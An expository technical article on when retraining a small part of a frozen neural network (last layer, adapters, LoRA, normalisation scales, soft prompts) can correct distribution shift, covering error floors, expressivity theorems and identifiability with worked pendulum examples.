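# When Retraining a Small Part of a Neural Network Is Enough Under Distribution Shift, and When It Fails

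## What is frozen, what is retrained and what can shift

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most of them are entries in the weight matrices that each layer uses to transform the previous layer's output. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. A trained network usually does well on new examples of the same kind but often does much worse on another kind. For example, a classifier trained on clean photographs loses accuracy on blurred ones. The original training data form the source domain, and the data the network must now handle form the target domain. A distribution shift is any difference between the two domains in the distribution of inputs, the distribution of outputs, or the relation between inputs and outputs.

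The obvious remedy is full fine-tuning, which continues training every parameter on target data. The alternative is to keep most parameters at their source values and retrain a few. When target data are scarce, full fine-tuning can overwrite things the network learned from the source and still needs. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes this risk central to its case for freezing. Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage when a model is adapted many times. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a hundred fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, would fill about 35 terabytes, while one frozen copy and a hundred small add-ons would fill roughly 354 gigabytes.

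### The set-up

Write the model as f(x; θ, w), where x is the input, θ the frozen part and w the retrained part. The notation follows Blanke and Lelarge (2023), in *Interpretable Meta-Learning of Physical Systems*. The retrained part can be a subset of the original parameters or something new bolted on, and *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, allows for both. Given n target examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss ℓ that measures the error of a prediction, adaptation chooses

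ŵ = the value of w that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ, w), yᵢ).

The aim, though, is a low value of a different quantity, the expected loss over the whole target domain:

L(ŵ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ, ŵ), y)].

Only target examples outside the n used for retraining can show whether the network does well on the target distribution. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the source was the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the target sample was 1,000 corrupted images. A network with millions of free parameters can fit 1,000 images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

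### Common choices of the retrained part

The oldest choice is to retrain only the last layer, which is called linear probing. The frozen layers below it turn each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer takes weighted sums of them. With 1,000 features and ten classes, the retrained parameters w are 10,000 weights and ten offsets. If the loss is squared error, finding ŵ is ordinary least squares.

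One can also retrain an early block and freeze everything after it. If the network is a chain of layers fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, this means retraining f₁ and leaving f₂ to fₙ unchanged. This makes sense when the inputs have changed in a way that a new first block can undo, although the older practice is to retrain the end of the network. Lee and colleagues call retraining any short run of consecutive layers "surgical fine-tuning".

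Retraining only the scales and shifts of normalisation layers makes w much smaller. A normalisation layer rescales the values passing through it to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, so a layer of width d has 2d parameters to retrain. A similar method retrains only the additive offsets (biases) of the ordinary layers. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of parameter-efficient methods, had to add these biases before training them, because recent language models often have none.

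An adapter is a small new module inside the frozen network. The adapter in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) reduces d features to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original features. This takes 2md + d + m parameters, or 129,064 for d = 1,000 and m = 64. The adapter initially changes its input very little, so training starts from close to the source model's behaviour. On BERT, a Google language model of 2018, adapters averaged 80.0 on the GLUE suite of language tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. Retraining only the normalisation parameters did not perform well.

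A low-rank update, usually called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and rank 4, B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, so training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000. The change to the matrix can then act along at most four independent directions. B starts at zero, so here too the model begins unchanged. After training, one can add BA into W₀ and run the network at its original speed. Researchers have published many variants, but *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that plain LoRA matches most of them in recent comparisons that carefully tune the learning rate.

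The smallest w in common use is a short context vector. In *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022) trained one network on several related physical systems at once, setting its weights for each system to θ₀ + Mw. The base weights θ₀ and the matrix M are shared across systems and frozen after training, while w is specific to each system. In their experiments, w had at most two entries. Prompt tuning is a loose counterpart for language models. It trains a few vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

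### Size and placement

Those two context entries change weights throughout the network, while the 10,010 numbers in the last layer affect only the network's final step. The size of w is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network it affects. Comparisons that hold the size fixed show that where w acts in the network can matter a good deal.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared low-rank updates of similar size on different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Rank-128 updates to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, did clearly better than rank-256 updates to the attention matrices, which mix information between positions. The feed-forward updates had 0.24 billion parameters and the attention updates had 0.25 billion. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many later papers followed them.

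How much the choice of trainable parameters matters also depends on the training signal. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze A and trained a fixed number of entries of B, chosen either at random or by the size of their gradients (a parameter's gradient measures how the loss changes as that parameter changes). When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked examples, random choice averaged 61.6% over seven benchmarks and the gradient-based choices about 62%. Under reinforcement learning, where the model gets only a reward for its answers, training 10,000 randomly chosen entries raised its score on the school-mathematics test GSM8K only from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training the same number chosen by gradient size raised it to 64.2%. They attribute this to gradients from worked examples pointing in much the same direction at every step, so that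 training almost any subset of entries helps, whereas reinforcement-learning gradients mostly cancel and only a few entries move consistently in one direction. The gap was smaller for models that started out stronger. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 79.6% with random choice and 85.2% with gradient-based choice.

Spreading the retrained weights w across all layers is sometimes better than concentrating them in a few, but not always. On GLUE, Houlsby and colleagues found that BERT lost accuracy quickly as they retrained fewer of its top layers, while adapters in every layer stayed accurate with far fewer parameters. On 17 other classification tasks, retraining a well-chosen number of top layers averaged 74.0%, against 73.3% for adapters. Recent evidence from robotics is suggestive at best. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested a method that first diagnoses where to retrain. Across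 five altered scenes, it succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 trials per scene, against 8 to 18 for the strongest rival small-part method in each scene, but the margin was not statistically significant in any single scene.

Wherever w is placed, retraining it works well only if the frozen weights are useful. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, tested this with a network that predicts the airflow around airfoils (wing cross-sections) in place of a compute-intensive simulation. They froze the trained network, added an adapter that increased the parameter count by 5%, and trained the adapter on 1,000 simulations of a new family of shapes. The error in lift was 0.0412, against 0.0537 for a network trained from scratch on the same simulations. The same adapter on a frozen network with random weights gave an error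 of 0.1117. These results come from a single draw of the data, but the gap is large. An earlier experiment in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Image classifiers with random frozen weights and trainable normalisation layers were less accurate than small, fully trained networks with about as many trainable parameters, by up to 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Where a shift enters

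Shifts differ in which stage of the computation they disturb. A greasy phone lens produces an input shift because it changes the pixels but not the scene or its correct label. Lee and colleagues idealise this as x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix and the label y is unchanged.

When intermediate features shift, the raw input still looks ordinary. Suppose a classifier learned the class "vegetable" from carrots and cabbages and is then tested on artichokes. The photographs are just as sharp and the label means the same thing, but artichokes lack the shapes and textures that indicated a vegetable in training. Researchers build test sets for this kind of shift by using the same classes in both domains but different subclasses within them.

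In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change, as when the users of a mail service decide that newsletters are no longer junk. The idealised form is y′ = ty for some number t. Lee and colleagues also include cases where the source labels correlate with an irrelevant attribute, such as hair colour with gender in a set of celebrity portraits, and the correlation does not hold in the target data.

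Sorting a real shift into these types takes judgement. Lee and colleagues placed tissue images from different hospitals near the input type because the lighting differs, and satellite images of different regions near the feature type because buildings differ in shape and spacing. These placements are reasonable given how the images look, but they were not measured. One target domain can also contain several shifts at once. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) studies a driving model whose camera images and text inputs both change, measures which layers each change affects, and freezes the layers that neither affects.

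### Parameter changes and class changes

These types describe where a shift enters the network, but not how much the process behind the data has changed. A signal class is a family of signals that come from the same structure and differ only in the values of some parameters. Signal processing has long used the term in a similar way. *Xampling at the Rate of Innovation* (2011), for example, deals with classes in which a finite number of parameters per unit of time determines the signal, such as trains of pulses with two parameters per pulse.

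For physical systems the structure is usually an equation. Blanke and Lelarge use a motor-driven pendulum,

I q̈ + m g sin q = u,

where q is the angle, q̈ its acceleration, u the applied torque, I the inertia, m the mass and g the strength of gravity (the length is one unit). A heavier pendulum has another m and belongs to the same class. *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics* (2025) likewise treats pendula of different masses and lengths as a single system with two variable parameters. Friction adds a term to the equation, and if the original family had no such term, a pendulum with friction is in a new class.

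The class has to be defined by how the signal arises. If a shift counted as within the class whenever retraining a small part succeeded, the claim that retraining a small part works within a class would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

Appearance is also a poor guide to the kind of shift, because one equation can produce very different trajectories. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study families of the form ẋ = f₀(x) + p f₁(x), in which moving the single parameter p past a tipping point changes the behaviour qualitatively. For example, solutions of the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, settle to a steady state at low values of one parameter and become chaotic at higher ones. Earlier models of such families usually needed fine-tuning or complete retraining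 to cross the tipping point, so a definition based on success would have put the two regimes in different classes.

The airfoil study shows the opposite mismatch. Pochinapeddi and colleagues adapted their network to new wing shapes under the same modelled physics, and separately to the same new shapes with an added model of the transition from smooth to turbulent flow. Flow speed, angle and Reynolds number (the ratio of inertia to viscosity in the flow) covered the same ranges throughout. With 1,000 target simulations and full fine-tuning, the earlier training was worth 3.25 times the data in the first case and 2.58 times in the second. With 5,000, the order reversed, to 1.56 and 1.86, so the change in physics went with a smaller benefit only at the smaller budget.

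The definition depends on how the class is chosen. Two equations can be merged into a larger family by adding a parameter that switches between them, which turns a change of class into a change of parameter value. The definition is therefore useful only if researchers fix the class, and list what may vary within it, before they see the adaptation results. This is fairly easy for a pendulum but much harder for photographs or text, where nobody can write down the generating process.

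### Three ways to fail

Suppose the frozen part reproduces the pendulum equation exactly and w consists of I and m. If the target pendulum has friction, no values of I and m give the right torques. The error floor, which is the lowest target error any w can reach, is then above zero, and more data will not lower it. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding quantity an approximation gap and weighs it against the greater variance of full fine-tuning.

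Suppose now that there is no friction, but every target example records the pendulum held still at some angle. The acceleration is then zero, so the term with I vanishes, and even a million such examples would determine m but give no information about I. The adapted model fits all of them and can still be badly wrong once the pendulum swings.

The last failure comes from having too little data. Two noisy measurements of a swinging pendulum are enough to solve for I and m, but the noise causes errors in both. A low-rank update with 8,000 trainable parameters and a hundred examples can fit noise far more easily.

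## Whether the retrained part can express the change

### The error floor

For a frozen part θ, the error floor is

L*(θ) = inf over w of E[ℓ(f(x; θ, w), y)].

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, so settings of w may approach the floor L*(θ) without reaching it. The expectation is over the whole target domain, so the number of target examples n does not appear in the formula. More examples lead to a better choice of w, but every choice ŵ still satisfies L(ŵ) ≥ L*(θ).

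We can calculate the floor for the pendulum with friction. Let the true torque be I q̈ + m g sin q + c q̇, where c is the strength of the friction, and let w contain only I and m. Over any periodic motion, the velocity q̇ is uncorrelated with both q̈ and sin q, so the best w is the true I and m, and the floor for squared error is c² E[q̇²]. If c = 0.1 and the mean squared velocity is 4, the floor is 0.04.

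The loss on a small training sample can be well below this floor. Two measurements are enough to solve for I and m exactly, so the training loss is zero, and it rises towards 0.04 as measurements accumulate. Freezing does not always account for the whole floor. If sensor noise adds a variance of 0.01 to the recorded torques, the floor becomes 0.05, but full fine-tuning could not get below 0.01, so freezing accounts for only the remaining 0.04.

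### Undoing a shift in one layer

Lee and colleagues prove two propositions about which layer can be retrained to correct for which shift. Their network has two layers, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer's weight matrix, v is the last layer's weight vector, and φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They assume that source training found weights B_src and v_src with zero source loss.

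Proposition 1 concerns the idealised input shift x′ = Ax, with A invertible. Retraining the first layer can always bring the loss to zero, because B = B_src A⁻¹ gives Bx′ = B_src A⁻¹Ax = B_src x, so the rest of the network receives what it received before the shift. Retraining the last layer may not be enough. Suppose the label is the first of two positive coordinates, the first layer passes on only that coordinate, so B_src = (1 0), and the shift swaps the two coordinates. The inputs (3, 5) and (4, 5), with labels 3 and 4, become (5, 3) and (5, 4). The frozen first layer outputs 5 for both, so any last layer must give them the same prediction. If the two inputs are equally common, the best prediction is 3.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.25. Changing the first layer to B_src A⁻¹ = (0 1) removes this error.

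Retraining the last layer fails here because the frozen first layer discarded the second coordinate. If the first layer had passed on both coordinates, with v_src = (1, 0), a new last layer v = (0, 1) would have repaired the swap. But the source task did not require the network to keep the second coordinate, and source accuracy would not have shown that it was missing.

The positive half of the proposition is also limited, because it assumes that the shift is invertible and that the first layer can hold any matrix. Lee and colleagues count Gaussian blur and brightness changes as invertible, but not pixelation, which destroys information. If a shift replaces both coordinates with their average, (3, 5) and (4, 4) both become (4, 4), so even full fine-tuning cannot recover their labels, 3 and 4. An image classifier's first layer usually applies the same small filters at every position, so it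 cannot swap two distant pixels, and undoing a wide blur may take several layers.

Proposition 2 concerns the idealised label shift, y′ = ty. Retraining the last layer always suffices, since v = t v_src multiplies every output by t, but retraining the first layer may not. Suppose t = −1 and all entries of v_src are positive, so that the network's outputs are never negative. Labels of 3 and 4 become −3 and −4. The closest output that any first layer can produce is 0, so the loss is at least (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. The main text of the paper misprints the formula at the end of Proposition 2 as "= 0". The appendix correctly gives the loss as above zero.

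Whether this failure occurs depends on the sign of t and on the frozen last layer. For positive t, retraining the first layer can express the change, because φ(tz) = tφ(z) and so setting B = tB_src multiplies the output by t. It can sometimes express t = −1 as well if the frozen last layer has weights of both signs. For example, if the output is φ(b₁x) − φ(b₂x), swapping b₁ and b₂ reverses its sign. Both negative results show that a floor can exist, but not how often one occurs in trained networks, which has to be measured experimentally.

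### How much a low-rank update can express

A low-rank update can reach any layer, but it restricts the kind of change. Suppose a single linear layer W₀ would fit the target domain perfectly if one changed it to W₀ + Δ. The singular value decomposition writes Δ as a sum of rank-one matrices, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, whose directions are mutually orthogonal and whose weights σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest terms. Its squared error, summed over the entries of the matrix, is the sum of the squared singular values that it discards:

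min ‖Δ − BA‖² = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

Suppose the change has singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 22. A rank-1 update leaves 6/22 (27%) of the change unexpressed, a rank-2 update leaves 2/22 (9%), and a rank-4 update leaves nothing. If the four values were equal, a rank-2 update would leave half. The fraction left over depends on how concentrated the change is in a few singular values, regardless of its overall size.

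The error in the matrix can differ from the error in the predictions. For a linear layer with squared loss, the two agree if the input features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of one. Otherwise, the relevant singular values are those of ΔΣ^½, where Σ = E[xxᵀ]. For example, if the target inputs have no component along v₁, the largest term of Δ has no effect on the output, so the update can omit it. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) makes a similar point about attention layers, where the rank needed to reproduce the target function can differ from the rank estimated from the singular values of the weight change. It derives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable error at each rank.

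The ranks of updates to different layers add up. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, first prove this for a chain of L linear layers. Let E be the gap between the target matrix and the product of the frozen matrices W_L … W₁. With a rank-R update in every layer, the smallest achievable error is σ_{RL+1}(E), the (RL+1)th largest singular value of E. If the gap has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, rank-1 updates in two layers leave an error of 1, and rank-2 updates in both layers reduce it to zero.

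The result requires the frozen matrices to be invertible. Certain sums of their product and low-rank pieces of the gap must also be invertible. In the proof, finding the change to layer l that produces a given change in the output requires multiplying by the inverses of the layers above and below it. If a frozen layer maps some direction to zero, no change made below that layer can reach the output along that direction. Random matrices meet the condition with probability one.

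Zeng and Lee extend the result to ReLU networks by choosing biases so large that every unit in the intermediate layers stays active, which makes those layers linear. The inputs must therefore be bounded and the biases trainable. Suppose the frozen network has M layers for each layer of the target network. An exact match then exists if

R ≥ maxᵢ rank(W̄ᵢ − Pᵢ) / M, rounded up,

where W̄ᵢ is the i-th target matrix and Pᵢ is the product of the M frozen matrices assigned to it.

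For example, suppose both networks have width 1,000, with 40 frozen layers and 10 target layers, so that M = 4. If the frozen network is unrelated to the target, the gaps have full rank and R must be 250. The updates then contain 20 million numbers, twice as many as the weights of the target network. If each gap has rank 16, R = 4 is enough and the updates contain 320,000 numbers. So the theorem shows that low-rank updates can turn any frozen network into any smaller one, but they save parameters only if the gaps between the two networks have low rank.

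For transformers, the architecture of most language models, Zeng and Lee prove a similar result for a target of the same size. It is enough to update mainly the attention matrices, with a rank of at most half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each position). The proof leaves out the skip connections that practical transformers use to carry each layer's input past the layer. For an embedding size of 4,096, the bound is a rank of 2,048, far above what people use. The theorem is better read as a guarantee that such updates can express the change in principle than as advice on choosing a rank.

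By contrast, Zeng and Lee show that if only the first layer is frozen and its weights are random, then with probability one no retraining of the last L − 1 layers can exactly reproduce even a one-layer ReLU target of the same width. One difficulty is that every input that makes all first-layer units negative becomes the same vector of zeros after the ReLU, so the later layers must give all such inputs the same output. The lemma rules out only an exact match, and a good approximation may still exist, especially in a wider network.

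### Scales and shifts alone

Retraining only normalisation parameters can express a good deal, even though a scale and a shift cannot mix one feature with another. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* tested this in networks with random frozen weights. A 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8,300 trainable scales and shifts, against 93.3% with all 1.7 million parameters trained. An 866-layer network with only its scales and shifts trained reached 82%. Training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead gave only 56%, so the position of the parameters matters as well as their number. About a third of the scales ended up near zero, which switches the corresponding features off.

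On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network's top five predictions included the correct class 32% of the time. Training only the output layer instead gave 2.7%, and training both gave up to 57%, more than the sum of the two separate results.

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, explain how scales can do the work of a full matrix. Put a diagonal matrix Γ of trainable scales between two frozen matrices. The product is

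W₂ΓW₁ = Σₖ γₖ (column k of W₂)(row k of W₁),

a weighted sum of fixed rank-one matrices with the scales γₖ as weights. A d × d target matrix has d² entries. If the middle layer has d² units and the frozen weights are random, the d² rank-one matrices are linearly independent with probability one, and some choice of scales therefore reproduces the target exactly. Their theorem does this for every layer of a ReLU network on bounded inputs.

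For d = 100, each target layer needs a middle layer of 10,000 units, with 10,000 scales to set and two million frozen random weights around them. The target layer has as many weights as there are scales, so here too the method saves no trainable parameters when the target is arbitrary. If the target's matrix has rank r, a width of dr is enough. Skip connections also let Giannou and colleagues use a deeper, narrower network. These results are about random networks and don't establish a minimum size below which the method must fail. A trained network of ordinary width has far fewer than d² units per layer, and how much its scales and shifts can express depends on features the theorem does not cover.

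### Prompts and prefixes

The vectors that prompt tuning trains form a soft prompt. Prefix-tuning adds such vectors at every layer. The limits of both come from the way attention works. At each position i, an attention head computes a weighted average tᵢ of vectors from the positions it can use, with weights that add up to one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that if a prefix vector s takes a share aᵢ of the weight, the new output is

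tᵢ′ = aᵢ W_V s + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ,

where W_V is a frozen matrix. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three words become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 if the prefix takes half. Their ratios stay the same. Within that layer, the prefix can add a fixed vector in varying amounts, but it cannot make the head favour a different word.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. On descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% and a one-vector prefix reached 0%. When a model had been trained on four tasks with no indication of which to perform, a prefix selected the wanted task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix produced a new combination of known tasks (sort, then add one) with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs. A rank-1 update with as many parameters as the prefix reached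 92% on the counting task in a four-layer model, where the prefix reached 0%.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating a prompt as evidence on which a pretrained predictor conditions. They derive criteria for identifying target tasks that no prompt can handle optimally and that require changing the weights.

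It is less clear whether the attention argument explains failures in large models. A prefix changes the output of its own layer, so it can alter the attention pattern of the next, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in modern language models and found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly. They attribute the poor performance to the share aᵢ instead, because a long prefix crowds out the input and a short prefix has little influence on a long input. Their remedy moves the prefix out of the weighted average, and in tests with few examples it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 percentage points on average. This result only partly supports their diagnosis, because the remedy also replaces the prefix with a more flexible trainable matrix.

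Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. This conflicts less than it appears to with limits on what the retrained part can express. The theorem shows only that some frozen weights exist for which every such function has a prefix, and someone adapting a model has to take the weights as they are. For a given one-layer transformer that meets certain assumptions, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a set of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit.

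Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to arbitrary transformers in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. The number of input-output pairs that a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length, and if the size of the vectors is bounded, that number has a fixed limit however long the prompt is. They also calculate that one earlier universality construction would need a prompt with more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ entries to store two short examples.

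Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the weights don't need to be specially built. With the right soft prompt, a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can almost surely approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Each prompt vector acts as a stored example, and attention averages the stored values, with more weight on examples close to the query. But for functions without sharp jumps in slope or value, cutting the squared error tenfold takes a prompt about 100 times longer if the inputs vary in two dimensions, and about a million times longer if they vary in ten.

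Hsu and Lai's construction is compatible with the negative results because its vectors grow with the length of the prompt, whereas the upper limit from Meyer and colleagues assumes bounded vectors. Its query is also a single position, so there are no ratios between words for the prompt to change.

Prompts made of ordinary text are even weaker, because a vocabulary of V words allows only Vᵐ prompts of length m. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of queries and a given error level, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of polynomial length.

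### Why training can miss a solution that exists

The error floor is the error at the best w, but gradient descent starts from a particular w and may never reach the best one. The example that Lee and colleagues use to show the weakness of the last layer also illustrates this. Let the source network be φ(bx) with b = 1 and positive inputs, and let the shift reverse the sign of every input. Setting b = −1 solves the problem exactly, as Proposition 1 guarantees. But at b = 1, bx′ is negative for every shifted input, so the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change in b doesn't alter that. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves b at 1.

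The theory is more encouraging for low-rank updates. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) assumes that a good low-rank solution exists and that the update has enough rank to represent it. Under further conditions, training ends either at such a solution or at a spurious one, which is easy to notice because it has high rank and large weights.

Zeng and Lee's theorems do not cover training. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points this out and derives the final loss that gradient training reaches at each rank. It also incorrectly describes Zeng and Lee's error bound as independent of rank, but the bound depends on rank through the singular value σ_{RM+1}. In Zeng and Lee's tests on networks of width 16, gradient training matched the theoretical optimum for linear models. For ReLU networks at low rank, it did better than their construction,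 so the rank in their theorem is sufficient but not always necessary.

A setting that expresses the change can exist and still be hard to find, and this is most true of text prompts. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of polynomial length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and people do find useful prompts.

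Experiments can therefore show a low floor more easily than a high one. One training run that reaches a low loss on plentiful target data shows that the floor is low, but a high final loss may reflect either a high floor or a poor search. A proof about attention supports the prefix's failure in the one-layer sorting model. On the counting task, training did not find a suitable prefix for networks with several layers, but one may still exist.

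## Whether the target data determine the retrained parameters

As with the pendulum held still, several settings of w may fit the target sample equally well but give different predictions elsewhere in the target domain. Parameters are identifiable from a set of data if only one setting fits the data best, or if the best-fitting settings differ only by a stated transformation that leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network together with their weights does not change its predictions.

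Recovering the true parameters is a stronger result than fitting the adaptation data, because the true parameters predict well throughout the target domain if the frozen part is correct.

### A pendulum at one frequency

The pendulum equation u = I q̈ + m g sin q has two values to retrain, the inertia I and the product mg. For small swings, sin q is close to q. If the pendulum swings at a single angular frequency ω, then q̈ = −ω²q and the equation becomes

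u ≈ (mg − Iω²) q.

Measurements at a single frequency ω determine only mg − Iω², however many there are. At ω = 2, a pendulum with I = 1 and mg = 10 gives 10 − 4 = 6, and a pendulum with I = 2 and mg = 14 gives 14 − 8 = 6. Any pair of the form I = 1 + δ, mg = 10 + 4δ fits the measurements at ω = 2 equally well. At ω = 3, the first pendulum gives 1 and the second gives −4, so the two models predict torques of opposite sign.

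Training does not resolve this. Suppose the source values are I = 1 and mg = 10, the target pendulum has I = 2 and mg = 14, and all the target data come from swings at ω = 2. The source model already fits these data perfectly, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the parameters unchanged. Held-out measurements at the same frequency would not reveal the problem. Although unfreezing more of the network can lower an error floor, it does not help here because extra free parameters only add ways to fit the same data.

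Data at a second frequency determine both values. If the coefficient is 6 at ω = 2 and 1 at ω = 3, subtracting one equation from the other gives 5I = 5, so I = 1 and mg = 10. With noisy data, the two frequencies need to be well apart. An error of 0.1 in the second coefficient shifts I by 0.02 if the frequencies are 2 and 3, but by 0.24 if they are 2 and 2.1. One large swing would also work in principle, since sin q is then no longer proportional to q. The difference between sin q and q is 16% at one radian but only 0.2% at a tenth of a radian, which noise can easily hide.

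When a model has the form w·v(x), where v(x) is a vector of frozen features and w is fit by least squares, all the best-fitting w give the same prediction at a new input x exactly when v(x) is a linear combination of the feature vectors of the adaptation inputs. The pendulum's feature vector is (q̈, sin q), which for small swings is about q(−ω², 1). At ω = 2 the feature vectors are all multiples of (−4, 1), and at ω = 3 they are multiples of (−9, 1), so data from ω = 2 don't determine the predictions at ω = 3. If the target pendulum only swings at ω = 2, the data determine every prediction needed, even though they determine neither I nor mg.

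The same dependence on the input appears in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), which models how students learn and forget. The paper proves that the data determine the model's parameters if the practice schedule includes rest periods and periods when the student practises each concept separately and at a varying rate. In simulations with such schedules, fitting the model recovered the parameters to machine precision and found all the links between concepts and their prerequisites. On observational data, without a designed schedule, the estimates degenerated.

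### Recovering physical parameters up to a linear map

Blanke and Lelarge designed a method called CAMEL (context-affine multi-environment learning) in which the retrained part enters linearly:

f(x; θ, w) = c(x; θ) + w·v(x; θ).

The network computes a number c(x) and r features v(x). Source training covers T tasks, such as T different pendula, and fits θ and a separate weight vector for each task, w₁, …, w_T. For a new task, θ stays frozen and ordinary least squares finds w in one step. This form suits many physical systems because their equations are linear in the quantities that vary. In the pendulum equation, for example, I multiplies q̈ and mg multiplies sin q.

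Least squares has a unique solution for the r weights only if the features of the target inputs span all r dimensions. Blanke and Lelarge write that having more samples than weights is enough, but for the pendulum, a thousand measurements at ω = 2 still leave a line of solutions.

Source training has its own identifiability problem because the network has to learn both the features and the weights. Let the true system be φ·ν(x), where φ holds the n physical parameters and ν(x) the true features. If the network learns weights w and features v, then for any invertible matrix A, replacing w with Aᵀw and v with A⁻¹v leaves every output unchanged. For example, the network might learn the features q̈ + sin q and q̈ − sin q. A pendulum with I = 1 and mg = 10 then has weights w₁ = 5.5 and w₂ = −4.5. These differ from the physical values, which can be recovered from I = w₁ + w₂ and mg = w₁ − w₂.

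Proposition 1 of the paper shows that such linear mixing is the only ambiguity, under these conditions (with c = 0 for simplicity):

- The training data for every task use the same N inputs x₁, …, x_N.
- The true features ν(xᵢ) at those inputs span all n dimensions.
- The true parameter vectors φₜ of the training tasks span all n dimensions.
- The number of learned features r is at least n and smaller than both N and T.
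- The training loss is exactly zero.

Then there are n × r matrices P and Q such that φₜ = Pwₜ for every training task, ν(xᵢ) = Qv(xᵢ) for every training input, and QPᵀ is the identity matrix.

The proof is short. Stack the learned features as the rows of a matrix V and the learned weights as the rows of W, and do the same with the true features and parameters to get V* and W*. Because the inputs are shared and the loss is zero,

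VWᵀ = V*W*ᵀ.

The true features span n dimensions, so V* has a left inverse L, meaning LV* is the identity. Multiplying both sides by L gives W*ᵀ = (LV)Wᵀ, so P = LV. Transposing the equation and multiplying by a left inverse M of W* gives Q = MW. Then QPᵀ = MWPᵀ = MW*, which is the identity.

Each of the two spanning conditions prevents a different failure. If all the training data came from swings at ω = 2, the rows of V* would be multiples of one vector and L would not exist. If instead every training pendulum had mg = 10I, the network could fit them all with the single feature q̈ + 10 sin q. No retrained weight on that feature could fit a target pendulum with a different ratio of mg to I, so the error floor would be above zero.

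The algebra does not depend on the upper limits on r, which exclude trivial solutions. In one such solution, r = T and the network gives each training task its own feature, so P is just a list of the tasks' true parameters. If c is not zero, the map from weights to parameters is affine, and the spanning conditions apply in n + 1 dimensions.

The proposition covers only the training tasks and training inputs, so the learned features could still be wrong at other inputs. Finding P also requires the true parameters of the training tasks. Blanke and Lelarge fit P to these parameters by least squares. When r = n, P is invertible, and anyone who knows the physical parameters of a new system can calculate w without any target data.

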